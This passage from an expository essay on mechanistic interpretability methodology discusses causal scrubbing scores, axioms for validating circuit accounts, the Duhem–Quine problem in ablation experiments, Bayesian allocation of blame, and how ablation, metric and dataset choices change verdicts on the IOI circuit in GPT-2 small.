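In the team's broad account, heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the string has as many opening as closing parentheses, and head 2.1 checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative, reading from right to left. This account scored 88%. The score rose to 93% when the team added that heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis.

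A more detailed version of the account then specified where the heads get their information. In this version, head 0.0 computes the proportion of open parentheses from each position to the end of the string, and the MLPs convert these proportions into pass or fail results that the later heads read.

| Account | Loss | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 0.0003 | 100% |
| Broad account | 0.52 | 88% |
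| Broad account with the check on the first parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% |
| The same, with the source of 1.0 and 2.0's information | 0.53 | 88% |
| The same, with the source of 2.1's information instead | 0.68 | 84% |
| Both sources specified | 1.22 | 72% |
| Model's answers shuffled among the strings | 4.30 | 0% |

The most detailed account combines up to 51 different inputs in one run, so it has far more chances to fail than the broad one. The 93% and 72% results therefore do not establish that the broad account is the better explanation. The broad account also leaves open how the heads obtain the information they use, which is much of what a reader would want to know.

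The 72% is also less impressive than it sounds. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so always guessing a 26% chance of balance, whatever the string, would give a loss of 0.573, less than half of the detailed account's 1.22. By the same formula, this constant guess would score 87%, almost as much as the first broad account. High scores are easy to get because the baseline's loss is so high. The model is extremely confident, so shuffling its answers produces many confident mistakes, which greatly increase the loss.

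The team later acknowledged that they should have included the constant guess in their results. They still thought the detailed account was meaningful, because the scrubbed model was overconfident and would probably beat the constant guess if recalibrated. The accuracy figures give this view some support, since the scrubbed model classified 82% of the strings correctly, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right about 74% of the time. So the detailed account captures something real, but 72% is a poor measure of how much.

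Adding detail can even raise the score for a bad reason. One version of the claim about head 2.1 scored 77%. When the team split the head's input into several terms and replaced each from a different string, the score rose to 84%, although the new account permitted more replacements. They concluded that mixing terms from different strings had weakened a misleading signal that the string was unbalanced, and they did not count the improvement as legitimate. They propose letting an adversary require that the terms be replaced together, which the account also permits.

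### False accounts that still score well

The broad account scored 88% even though it named the wrong feature. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 respond both to whether a string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and to whether it starts with an opening one. Most strings that pass the equal count test also start with an opening parenthesis, so the mistake lowered the score by only five points. The team admitted that the 88% score alone would not have led them to look for a better feature. If two features always occur together in the dataset, causal scrubbing cannot distinguish them.

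A claim about a particular head can also add little to an account's score. The account in which heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information from head 0.0 scored 88%. When the team replaced head 0.0's contribution with its output on a random string, the score was still 84%, so the claim about what head 0.0 computes added only four percentage points.

Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested the method on artificial programs whose workings they knew, and it often performed well. For a program that adds four digits in a particular order, they tried all 24 possible orders as hypotheses. Hypotheses equivalent to the true order had a loss of about zero, and the others did worse the more of the computation they got wrong.

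But they also constructed false accounts that scored 100%. In one case, a program is supposed to add up a list of numbers whose last entry is either 1 or −1. It adds them correctly and then adds 2 by mistake, so its error is always 2. The false account leaves out the last number, so scrubbing replaces that number at random. The error then becomes 0 a quarter of the time, 4 a quarter of the time, and 2 otherwise. The average is still 2, so the false account still scores 100%. This can happen only when the program makes errors that a replacement might accidentally correct. Looking at the error on each list separately would expose the false account, so Scheurer and colleagues recommend judging an account by its scores on individual examples instead of by the average.

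They also point out that an account can be too coarse to be informative. If a single node in the graph stands for "sorts the list", the test cannot show which of several sorting algorithms the model uses. Researchers have to divide that node into steps before the test can refute a claim about the algorithm.

In the discussion of their work, a member of the Redwood team replied that false hypotheses can make true predictions. On this view, causal scrubbing tests one especially demanding prediction of an account, so failing counts against the account but passing doesn't prove it. The same person rejected the complaint that the method is too strict, arguing that an author who believes a part is irrelevant should expect scrambling it to do no harm. That seems right for an account presented as complete, but it is less fair to one presented as a sketch, because the test treats every acknowledged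 gap as a claim of irrelevance.

Another weakness is that, before matching the model to the account, a researcher may replace the model's computation with any other that gives the same outputs, as in version 4 of the induction account. In an earlier draft of the same work, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call this one of the approach's biggest theoretical problems. A circuit account describes the model's intermediate steps, and the replacement can have different ones.

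Buck Shlegeris, one of the inventors of causal scrubbing, later wrote that he didn't really know what its scores meant, such as whether an account that scored 50% was mostly right with some details missing or basically wrong. He thought the work's main contribution was its negative results, including mediocre ones for the IOI circuit. These results helped persuade Redwood Research to stop working on interpretability. He suggested that few others adopted the method because it is a nuisance to implement and makes explanations look bad, in his view because they are bad. Another researcher replied that people had used it successfully on several very small models, and that a published account of how one such model does modular addition had held up quite well.

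### Checking every step of the account

Later work has tried to test accounts more directly. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns general ideas about circuits into statistical tests. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) places causal scrubbing within a general mathematical theory of when a simple causal model faithfully describes a complicated one.

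In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) object that causal scrubbing compares final outputs without directly checking that each step of the account corresponds to a step in the model. In their approach, the researcher divides the model into components and the account into the same number of steps. The researcher also supplies translations from the model's activations into the account's terms and back. The account then has to satisfy four conditions, which they call axioms.

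| Axiom | What the researcher does | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | Runs the model and the account separately from the start up to a given step | The model's translated activations and the account's result |
| Component equivalence | Gives one step of the account the model's own translated activations from just before it | The model's next translated activations and that step's result |
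| Prefix replaceability | Runs the account up to a given step, translates the result into activations and lets the model finish | The final answer and the untouched model's answer |
| Component replaceability | Replaces one component of the model with the corresponding step of the account | The final answer and the untouched model's answer |

Each condition has to hold at every step for at least a share 1 − ε of the inputs, where ε is the error rate. If αᵢ translates the activations after component i, M₁ to Mᵢ are the model's first i components and H₁ to Hᵢ are the account's first i steps, then prefix equivalence requires:

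Pr[αᵢ(Mᵢ(…M₁(x))) = Hᵢ(…H₁(α₀(x)))] ≥ 1 − ε

Researchers can estimate ε, with a confidence interval, by counting failures on a test set. An ε of 0.05 means that the account gets that step wrong on 5% of inputs, whereas a share of loss recovered has no such plain meaning.

The prefix conditions are necessary because errors can accumulate. Suppose an account has ten steps, each wrong on 5% of inputs when tested alone. If the errors fall on different inputs, the account could be wrong on half of all inputs. With twenty such steps, it could be wrong on every input. Palumbo and colleagues note that a well-known analysis of a modular addition model included evidence for something like their component conditions, but none for the prefix conditions.

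They applied all four conditions to that model and to a new one, a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. The new model was right on 99.76% of test formulas. On their account, its first layer works out the clauses and its second tries different true-or-false assignments to the variables, of which there are at most 32. They report evidence that the accounts of both models satisfy the axioms.

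Both models are tiny and perform tasks with exact answers. This suits the method, because its comparisons work only if the account uses discrete values. The researcher has to devise new translations for every account. Palumbo and colleagues consider the four conditions necessary but perhaps not sufficient. An account satisfies them only for a particular distribution of inputs and way of dividing the model into components.

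## Why can a failed test be blamed on something other than the account?

Deriving a prediction from an account, however exact, also requires assumptions about the experiment. If the prediction fails, one of those assumptions may be false even though the account is true.

If the name movers in the IOI circuit copy the right name to the output, removing them should greatly reduce the model's preference for "Mary", but it made little difference. Wang and colleagues kept their account and rejected the assumption that no other heads would take over, though a critic could conclude instead that the name movers hardly matter.

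Logic allows either response. If H is the account, A₁ to Aₙ are the assumptions and O is the predicted observation, the argument runs:

- If H, A₁, … and Aₙ are all true, then O happens.
- O did not happen.
- Therefore, at least one of H, A₁, … and Aₙ is false.

A failed test doesn't show whether the account or one of the other assumptions behind the prediction is false. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls it "holist underdetermination", to distinguish it from the problem that several theories may fit the same evidence.

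### Duhem's version and Quine's

In *Physical Theory and Experiment* (1906), the physicist Pierre Duhem used experiments on light to illustrate the problem. Franz Neumann had assumed that the vibrations in a polarized ray are parallel to its plane of polarization. Otto Wiener worked out that if Neumann was right, a beam meeting its own reflection at a certain angle should produce alternating light and dark bands. He ran the experiment, saw no bands and concluded that Neumann was wrong.

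But Wiener had also assumed that light consists of vibrations at right angles to the ray, that their average kinetic energy measures the light's intensity, and that a photographic plate darkens according to that intensity. Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's hypothesis by using a different kind of energy to measure intensity. The equivalent in circuit research would be keeping an account of a circuit by changing the metric used to test it.

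In Duhem's other, more famous example, Newton's followers held that light consists of tiny projectiles, and their theory implied that it travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water. Many physicists thought this proved that light does not consist of projectiles, but Duhem replied that Foucault had shown only that something in the whole system of Newtonian optics was false. The false part might have been the claim that light consists of projectiles, or some assumption about how water attracts and repels them. Duhem thought that physicists could have built a projectile theory to fit Foucault's result if they had wanted to.

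Duhem limited his argument to physics and thought that physiology was simpler. His example was a physiologist who cuts one root of a spinal nerve, expecting part of the body to lose movement but keep feeling, which is an ablation experiment like those in circuit research. *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis* (Gillies, 1995) argues that Duhem drew the line in the wrong place, since a single observation can refute some hypotheses in physics and probably can't refute some in physiology. Ablating an attention head is also less straightforward than cutting a nerve, because the researcher has to choose a value to replace the head's output.

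Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose an illness from symptoms affecting the whole body, whereas a watchmaker can take a broken watch apart and examine each piece. A neural network is like the watch in that researchers can observe it exactly, repeat an experiment perfectly and intervene at any point, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They therefore can't blame a failed prediction on measurement error. But some parts of a network, such as the backup name movers, behave differently when others are missing, so researchers, like the doctor, can't always study a part in isolation.

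In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), the philosopher W. V. O. Quine went much further than Duhem. He held that "the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science", and that people can keep any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs. For example, they could dismiss contrary evidence as a hallucination, or even revise the laws of logic. He added that in practice people prefer to change their beliefs as little as possible.

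*The Duhem Thesis* (Ariew, 1984) separates two claims grouped under the name "Duhem–Quine". The first is that a failed prediction doesn't show which hypothesis is false. The second is that we can always save a favourite hypothesis by adjusting something else. Duhem made only the first claim, and only about physics. Gillies also finds Quine's version implausible, because the group of assumptions under test never includes all of science. The astronomers who calculated the orbit of Uranus relied on many assumptions, but not on the assumption that bees make honey from nectar.

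Duhem's version of the argument is enough for circuit research, because nobody would defend the IOI account by revising logic, and the assumptions worth doubting are few enough to list.

### Five assumptions behind one ablation

In a hypothetical test of the S-inhibition heads, which are supposed to steer the name movers' attention away from "John", a researcher mean-ablates all four heads on a new set of IOI sentences. If the account is right, the logit difference should fall from about 3.5 to below 1, but it falls only to 3.3.

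When an ablation has little effect, Mechanistic Validity says the fault may lie in the claim about the component, the ablation method or the prompts. The test also assumes that the metric is suitable, the code is correct and other components don't compensate for the ablated one.

| Assumption | Excuse it permits | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| The replacement value removes the intended information and nothing else | "The average still contained the signal" | Look for the signal in the replacement values, and repeat the ablation on a task that shouldn't need these heads |
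| No other part compensates | "Other heads took over" | Compare what each later head sends to the output before and after the ablation |
| The metric tracks the behaviour | "The logit difference hid the effect" | Record each name's score separately, and how often the model prefers the right name |
| The prompts engage the mechanism | "The model solves these sentences another way" | Leave the model untouched and see whether the heads attend where the account says they should |
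| The code is right | "There must be a bug" | Replace the heads' outputs with identical copies, which should change nothing, and reproduce a published result |

The excuse about the replacement value could easily be correct. The S-inhibition heads mainly convey the position of the repeated name. Suppose the researcher averaged over sentences in which the repeated name always came second, as in "Mary and John … John". The position signal would be the same in every sentence, so the average would preserve it and the ablation would remove little that matters. Averaging over sentences with three unrelated names, as Wang and colleagues did, would settle the question. If the logit difference still didn't fall, the replacement value couldn't be blamed for the failed test.

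The same assumption can fail in the other direction. Suppose the account predicts that removing some head will not hurt the model's performance, but performance collapses. A defender can say that the replacement value was so unusual that it disrupted everything downstream. If that is true, the model should also do badly on tasks that have nothing to do with names.

A researcher can check for compensation by measuring how much the other heads' contributions to the logit difference rise after the ablation. If those heads took over, the total rise should roughly equal the amount the ablation removed. In the invented test, more than 2 of the predicted drop is missing, so a total rise of 0.2 couldn't explain it. The researcher can also hold the later parts of the model at their usual outputs, except for the heads that are supposed to read the signal, so that nothing else can react to the ablation.

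Blaming the metric is less plausible here, because the S-inhibition heads are supposed to help the model tell the names apart, and the logit difference measures how well it does that. A defender who switches to another metric needs a reason that doesn't depend on the result. Mechanistic Validity warns of cases where researchers set a threshold for the logit difference in advance, miss it and then report accuracy instead.

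The possibility that the prompts are at fault is harder to rule out. If the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and the name movers attend to "Mary", as they do in the original sentences, the mechanism is probably at work, but attention patterns alone don't prove it. If the heads attend elsewhere, the defender may be right that the prompts don't trigger the mechanism. Even then, the account covers fewer sentences than its readers may have thought.

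A test can also fail because of a bug in the code, and bugs are common enough to matter. If a name in the new sentences takes up two tokens instead of one, every later token shifts by one position, and code that ablates a fixed position after the name will ablate the wrong token. Running the code on the original sentences wouldn't reveal this bug, because their tokens are in the positions the code was written for. The researcher has to print the tokens of the new sentences and check their positions.

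These checks also rely on assumptions, so Duhem's problem arises again for each of them. A check is still useful as long as it doesn't depend on the assumption in doubt, and counting the tokens in a name requires far less trust than interpreting an ablation.

### Is there always a way out?

To save the account, a defender who blames a failed test on a wrong assumption still has to find revised assumptions that are not trivial and that, together with the account, imply what actually happened. Grünbaum points out in *The duhemian argument* that logic doesn't guarantee such assumptions exist, so the question has to be settled case by case.

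A defender can always rescue an account trivially by assuming, without contradiction, that an unknown factor cancelled the expected effect this time. Ariew argues that Grünbaum's point works against Quine but not against Duhem, who never claimed that a rescue is always possible. Quine later wrote to Grünbaum that the argument was persuasive and that his own thesis, as he had used it, was "probably trivial".

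Grünbaum's demand for a non-trivial rescue is unusually easy to enforce in a small network. The claim that other heads took over meets it only if such heads exist, and GPT-2 small has just 144 to check. If none of them changes by enough, and the MLPs don't either, the defender has to find another explanation, and "something somewhere compensated in a way we can't detect" would be trivial.

Often more than one non-trivial way to rescue the account remains, and Duhem thought scientists then had to use good sense to decide what to change. He imagined one physicist who protects a theory by adding corrections and another who replaces its foundations. Neither makes a logical error, but one of them may still be unreasonable. Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the projectile theory of light for years by adding one assumption after another, while Augustin-Jean Fresnel kept producing new experiments in favour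 of waves. Biot gave up after Foucault's result. He could have held out without contradicting himself, but Duhem thought that would have shown a lack of good sense.

Duhem's appeal to good sense is not much help as a method. He admitted that good sense is vague, that both sides in a dispute usually claim to have it, and that vanity makes scientists too easy on their own theories. Gillies accepts the idea but considers it the start of an analysis, not a solution. He also notes that Duhem himself rejected atoms, Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism and Einstein's theory of relativity.

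Two episodes in astronomy show that a failed prediction alone may not be enough to determine whether the theory or another assumption is wrong. When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory and rejected the assumption that there were no further planets. They calculated where the unknown planet should be, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune less than a degree away. Le Verrier then tried the same approach with Mercury, whose orbit was also slightly off, and proposed a planet called Vulcan, but nobody could find it. The discrepancy was tiny, about 41 seconds of arc per century, but this time Newton's theory was at fault. Einstein's theory of 1915 gave 42.89 seconds, well within the margin of error.

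Gershman (2019) uses Neptune to argue that assumptions invented to save a theory can lead to discoveries. Astronomers used Adams and Le Verrier's assumption to decide where to point their telescopes. They could test Le Verrier's assumption about Mercury the same way, so its failure was informative.

### Dividing the blame with probabilities

Bayesian philosophers try to replace good sense with a calculation. They assign a starting probability to the theory and to each assumption, then use Bayes' rule to work out how much a failed prediction should lower each one. Gershman lists Jon Dorling and Michael Strevens among those who have taken this approach.

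Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, examines another case from astronomy. The moon appeared to be gradually speeding up, and Pierre-Simon Laplace seemed to have explained this with Newton's theory. Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's calculation, so the same observations conflicted with the theory. Most astronomers kept the theory and instead gave up the background assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the earth's rotation were too small to matter.

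Dorling gives Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the assumption 0.6 before the conflict. Afterwards, the theory is still at about 0.897, while the assumption has fallen to about 0.003. The assumption falls much further than the theory even when it starts out more probable. When Dorling starts with 0.6 for the theory and 0.9 for the assumption, the theory falls only to 0.56 and the assumption falls to 0.067. This is mainly because hardly any rival to Newton's theory could explain the observations either. Dorling gives rivals that could explain them only 2% of the probability that Newton's theory is false.

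For the invented S-inhibition test, let H be the account and A the claim that all five assumptions hold. Suppose that H has a probability of 0.6 and that H and A are independent. If both are true, the prediction can't fail. If only H is false, the prediction fails with a probability of 0.8. If A is false, it fails with a probability of 0.5, whether or not H is true.

If the researcher trusts the experiment, with P(A) = 0.9, the calculation is:

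P(failure | H) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

P(failure | not H) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77

P(H | failure) = (0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.77) ≈ 0.09

The account has gone from probable to improbable. If P(A) is 0.5 instead, the first two figures become 0.25 and 0.65, and the probability of H falls only to 0.37. Someone who doubts the experiment can therefore still take the account fairly seriously after the same result.

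If the five assumptions are independent and equally probable, each needs a probability of about 0.98 for A to reach 0.9. If each has a probability of 0.87, A is only about 0.5. The checks in the table therefore matter even when no single assumption looks doubtful.

If P(A) starts at 0.9, the failed test lowers it only to 0.85, so a researcher who trusted the experiment that much can't then call it probably flawed without further evidence. A researcher who starts with P(A) = 0.5 must also claim less from a success. A correct prediction would raise P(H) from 0.6 to 0.76, compared with 0.86 for someone who trusts the experiment.

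Several weak tests can together be as informative as one strong test if they don't share their assumptions. With P(A) = 0.5 for each test, a second failure lowers P(H) from 0.37 to 0.18, and a third lowers it to 0.08. Three failures would be much weaker evidence against H if all three tests used the same faulty ablation.

Mayo, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, argues that this doesn't solve Duhem's problem because it doesn't help to decide which hypothesis to blame, something scientists often manage to do. Even Hartmann (2024), who defends Bayesian methods, doubts that Dorling's treatment would have impressed the philosopher Imre Lakatos, and recalls that Mayo called it "Dorling's Homework Problem". As in homework, the answer is easy once someone supplies the numbers. The 0.6 and 0.8 above are invented, and two researchers who disagree about P(A) will still disagree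 after the calculation.

Mayo seems right that the formula can't identify whether the account or another assumption is at fault. In *Duhem's problem revisited*, Dietrich and Honenberger (2020) distinguish the logical form of the problem from the epistemic form, which concerns what scientists have reason to believe, and they stress the role of additional information in solving the epistemic form. For an ablation test, researchers get that information by examining the tokens, the other heads and the replacement values. The Bayesian treatment is still useful because it shows how much such information would change the conclusion. For example, raising P(A) from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the result from 0.37 to 0.09.

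### Vague accounts and doubtful assumptions

So far, a definite prediction has followed from the account. Suppose the researcher had claimed only that the S-inhibition heads "are involved in" IOI. A small drop in the logit difference would then be unsurprising even if the claim were true and the experiment sound. The table shows the probability of the account after the same small drop, for accounts of varying vagueness, with everything else unchanged, including the starting probability of 0.6.

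| Chance of this result if the account is true and the assumptions hold | P(A) = 0.9 | P(A) = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact account) | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 (hedged account) | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 0.7 (vague account) | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The failed test barely lowers the probability of the vague account, because the result is almost as likely if the account is true (0.7) as if it is false (0.8). Better experiments can't do much to change this. Raising P(A) from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the probability of the exact account by 28 percentage points and that of the vague account by one.

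Hedging alone or a doubtful experiment alone leaves the probability at a little under 0.4, and the two together leave it at 0.48. The combination is worse in practice, because the table treats vagueness and the quality of the experiment as separate, but a vague account also makes the assumptions harder to check. In the IOI account, the S-inhibition heads carry the position of the repeated name, so we can check whether a replacement value still contains that information. If the account were only that the heads are involved, nobody could tell what the ablation was supposed to remove, which metric should have responded, or which sentences should have engaged the mechanism.

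Researchers who don't trust their ablations also have good reason to word their claims cautiously, and a cautious "contributes to" then gives the next researcher no reason to improve the ablation. When a test fails, a defender can first blame the method and then, if the method turns out to be sound, reinterpret the claim. Mechanistic Validity gives examples of such reinterpretation, in which low faithfulness becomes "the circuit is distributed" and inconsistent results become "the mechanism is context-dependent". Both descriptions can be true, but they are suspicious if they appear only after the test has failed.

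### When the assumption really is at fault

Sometimes the experiment is to blame for a failed test, not the account. Suppose a researcher zero-ablates all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small and the logit difference stays at 3.56. Without attention heads, information about the earlier names can't reach the end of the sentence. No account of IOI is compatible with this result, so the researcher should look for a bug.

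Less extreme cases work like Dorling's. Suppose that nearly every rival account makes the same prediction as H, so that the test has a 0.02 chance of failing when only H is false, instead of 0.8. With P(A) = 0.9, a failed test then lowers H only from 0.6 to 0.52, while A falls from 0.9 to 0.13. So before giving up an account, it is worth asking whether any serious alternative would have predicted the result better.

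When removing the name movers had so little effect, Wang and colleagues had a different kind of reason to blame an assumption. They could identify the backup heads that took over, which meets Grünbaum's demand for a non-trivial rescue. Their path patching results also didn't depend on the assumption in doubt, because the later heads received no change to respond to. If the logit difference had not dropped under path patching, the backup heads could not have explained why.

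## How much do the ablation, the metric and the dataset change the verdict?

Blaming a failed test on the ablation, the metric or the dataset is plausible only if a different choice could have changed the result. Researchers have retested the same circuits under many different choices, and the scores often change enough to turn a pass into a failure.

### Retesting the 87%

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind every ablation experiment: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate parts or the connections between them, what replacement value to use, which token positions to intervene at, whether to destroy a signal or restore one, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it. They compared seven earlier papers and found that no two made the same six choices.

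Their main case is the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues described it as a set of connections between heads, but they got the 87% by ablating whole heads. This test is more lenient because it keeps every connection between heads in the circuit, including connections that the circuit leaves out. For example, the previous token heads could still send information directly to the name movers. Miller and colleagues ablated the connections instead, then varied several other choices.

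| Change to the original test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of heads | Much higher |
| Resample instead of averaging | Lower, though the drop is statistically significant only for heads |
| Ablate at every token position, not only those the circuit specifies | Consistently lower |
| Average over more sentences with three unrelated names | Rises steadily |
| Use only sentences in which the subject's name comes first | Higher than with the other name order |
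| Work out a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

The version that best matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it ablates connections and respects token positions. Its median score was well over 100%, so the isolated circuit separated the two names by more than the full model does. A faithful circuit should match the model, so this score is no better than 87%. Miller and colleagues think scores above 100% or below 0% would have made the original team much less confident, and might have led them to include different connections.

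Resampling and averaging give different results because an average over many sentences carries no particular name, whereas a resampled output carries the names from one other sentence and can push the model towards a specific wrong answer. The effect is clearest in another circuit that Miller and colleagues retested, from a model that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model reduces its accuracy to chance, about 33%. Resampling the whole model reduces it to 0%, because the replacement always comes from an athlete in a different sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling but did far better under mean ablation. The 0% score doesn't refute the original work, which tried to locate where recall happens and didn't claim to have the full circuit.

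### Two ways to average two prompts

The last row of the table involves no change to the experiment at all, only to the arithmetic. Let M be the full model's logit difference on a prompt and C the circuit's. Wang and colleagues averaged first and divided afterwards:

score = mean(C) / mean(M)

The alternative is to divide first:

score = mean(C / M)

Two invented prompts are enough to separate them.

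| | Full model (M) | Circuit (C) | C / M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 160% |

The first formula gives 6.1 / 7.0, or 87%. The second gives the average of 75% and 160%, which is 117.5%. The circuit falls short of 100% on one prompt and exceeds it on the other, and neither score is close to 87%.

The first formula is the more sensible summary, because the second can give enormous scores when the model barely distinguishes the names. If M is 0.01 and C is 1, the prompt scores 10,000%. Miller and colleagues found real prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. So the higher figure from the second formula is a weak argument against Wang and colleagues.

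The spread is a better argument, since scores varied by up to 50 percentage points even within the middle half of the prompts. A circuit can therefore average 87% while matching the model on few individual prompts, because errors in opposite directions cancel. False accounts got perfect scores under causal scrubbing for the same reason.

### A connection that belongs only under zero ablation

Miller and colleagues tested whether the disagreement goes away when we know how the model works. They used a tiny transformer whose weights had been set by a compiler, without any training, so that it ran a known program. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the input "y, x, z, x, w", the correct output is 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4.

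The model has a direct connection from the input to the attention head in its second layer. The head uses only the position of each token from this connection. Does the connection belong to the circuit?

Whether a connection that carries only position information has to be in the circuit can depend on the ablation method. Resampling replaces the connection's value with its value from another input. Position 3 is position 3 in every input, so the replacement carries the same position information, the output doesn't change, and the connection doesn't have to be in the circuit. Zero ablation removes the position information and the model fails, so the connection has to be included. The two methods give different circuits even though nobody disputes the weights, the program or the inputs.

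Arthur Conmy and colleagues had earlier tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on the model. The methods used resampling or an approximation of it, but the answer key listed the connections needed under zero ablation, so all three seemed to fall short. When Miller and colleagues switched to the resampling answer key and adapted two of the methods to ablate connections instead of whole parts, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

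Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". The claim that a circuit is sufficient for IOI therefore means something different under mean ablation than under zero ablation. Replacing activations with their mean over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to select the right name. Zero ablation removes that information too, so the circuit would also have to determine that a name comes next.

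A defender who says "zero ablation was the wrong test" may therefore be specifying for the first time which task the circuit was supposed to do, rather than identifying a fault in the experiment. In that case, the original account was vague about the task, and this became clear only when somebody chose a method its author hadn't used.

### "Disconfirmed" or "method-conditional"?

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict* judges the same evidence more harshly. It classifies the claim that the IOI circuit is sufficient as "disconfirmed" and the original result as an artifact of mean ablation. The figures behind this verdict need checking.

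According to Mechanistic Validity's *Internal Validity* (2026), Miller and colleagues showed that the circuit's faithfulness ranges from 87% under mean ablation to below 50% under other methods. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 3* attributes the figure below 50% to resampling. But the text of Miller and colleagues' paper gives no such figure. It reports that resampling lowers the score, subject to the qualification about statistical significance in the table above.

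Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) later retested the 26-head circuit in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. It scored 0.956 under mean ablation and 0.644 under resampling, on a scale where the fully ablated model scores 0 and the intact model scores 1, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the 87%. The resampling score is above one half but below 0.70, the pass mark that Mechanistic Validity sets for sufficiency. The circuit may well deserve to fail under resampling, but not because of the figure that Mechanistic Validity cites.

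*Internal Validity* contains a second mistake. It says that mean-ablating the name movers lowers the logit difference from 3.56 to 0.46, and rates those heads as strongly necessary. But 0.46 is the gap in logit difference between the full model and the whole 26-head circuit, which is evidence about whether the circuit is sufficient, not whether the name movers are necessary. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, so the model could do without them.

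Mechanistic Validity isn't consistent about the verdict either. Its *Case Study* marks the sufficiency of the IOI circuit as a pass that depends on the method. The two verdicts can be reconciled, because *Verdict* rejects sufficiency under "distribution-respecting ablation" but accepts that it still holds under mean ablation. However, Wang and colleagues measured sufficiency only under mean ablation. "Disconfirmed" would be fair if resampling were the right test and averaging a poor substitute, but Miller and colleagues say there often isn't a clearly correct method.

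### 15,840 analyses of one task

Miller and colleagues mostly changed one or two choices at a time, whereas Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven choices together to find out whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would reach the same conclusion. This matters in practice because European Union law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work. Mahale fixed the plan and the thresholds for success before the main run, and took every setting from published software or research.

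The model was GPT-2 small and the task was IOI. The settings were the objective used to find circuits, the ablation, the corrupted sentences, the metric, the size threshold, the prompt version and the random sample of prompts. One of the seven objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. Of these, 7,561 each produced a circuit that met the size threshold, and the other 8,279 produced none.

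A fixed program then turned each circuit into a simple claim about whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. Mahale's measure of disagreement is the chance that two randomly chosen combinations give different claims:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here N is the number of combinations and n_c is the number that gave claim c.

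| Pairs compared | Different claims |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% |
| Pairs with the same ablation | 70.1% |
| Pairs with the same metric | 59.4% |
| All pairs, with size left out of the claim | 57.3% |
| Pairs of equal size, with size left out of the claim | 27.1% |

The most common claim, at 41.1% of the total, was that the behaviour depends on early layers and a distributed circuit. The second most common, at 28.5%, was that it depends on late layers and a sparse circuit. An analyst who tried only one combination could easily have reported either claim.

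The 73.2% overstates the problem, though. Of the 7,561 circuits, about a third had ten connections and more than a quarter had 10,000, which is nearly a third of the model's 32,491. It isn't surprising that circuits of such different sizes lead to different descriptions. The 27.1% is fairer, because it comes from comparing circuits of equal size and only on which layers matter. Still, more than one pair in four disagreed, which is a lot for such a crude question.

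The discovered circuits were still more stable than chance, since randomly drawn circuits of equal size disagreed about the layers in 38.2% of pairs. Without the correction for size, the random circuits appear more stable, but Mahale warns that this is an artifact. A random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every part of the model and so always leads to the same claim.

Standardizing only one setting would not help much. The ablation and the corrupted sentences together explain most of the variation in circuit size, while the metric explains less than 1%. Yet disagreement about the claims fell most when the metric was held fixed.

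The study covers one model and one task, and it discarded 52% of the combinations, unevenly across metrics. One metric lost 13 of its 3,960 combinations, another lost 78%, and a single metric supplied more than half of the claims. Mahale planned a replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper appeared. The claims are also much cruder than a circuit account. "Mainly late layers" doesn't explain what any head does, so we can't infer from the study how often analysts would disagree about the three-step algorithm.

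### Kisses, necklaces and wrong answers

The choice of sentences also matters, even among those that clearly belong to the task. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, searched for the inputs on which a circuit differs most from its model. They paired each of 1,000 IOI sentences with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and resampled everything outside the circuit for all million pairs. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ more.

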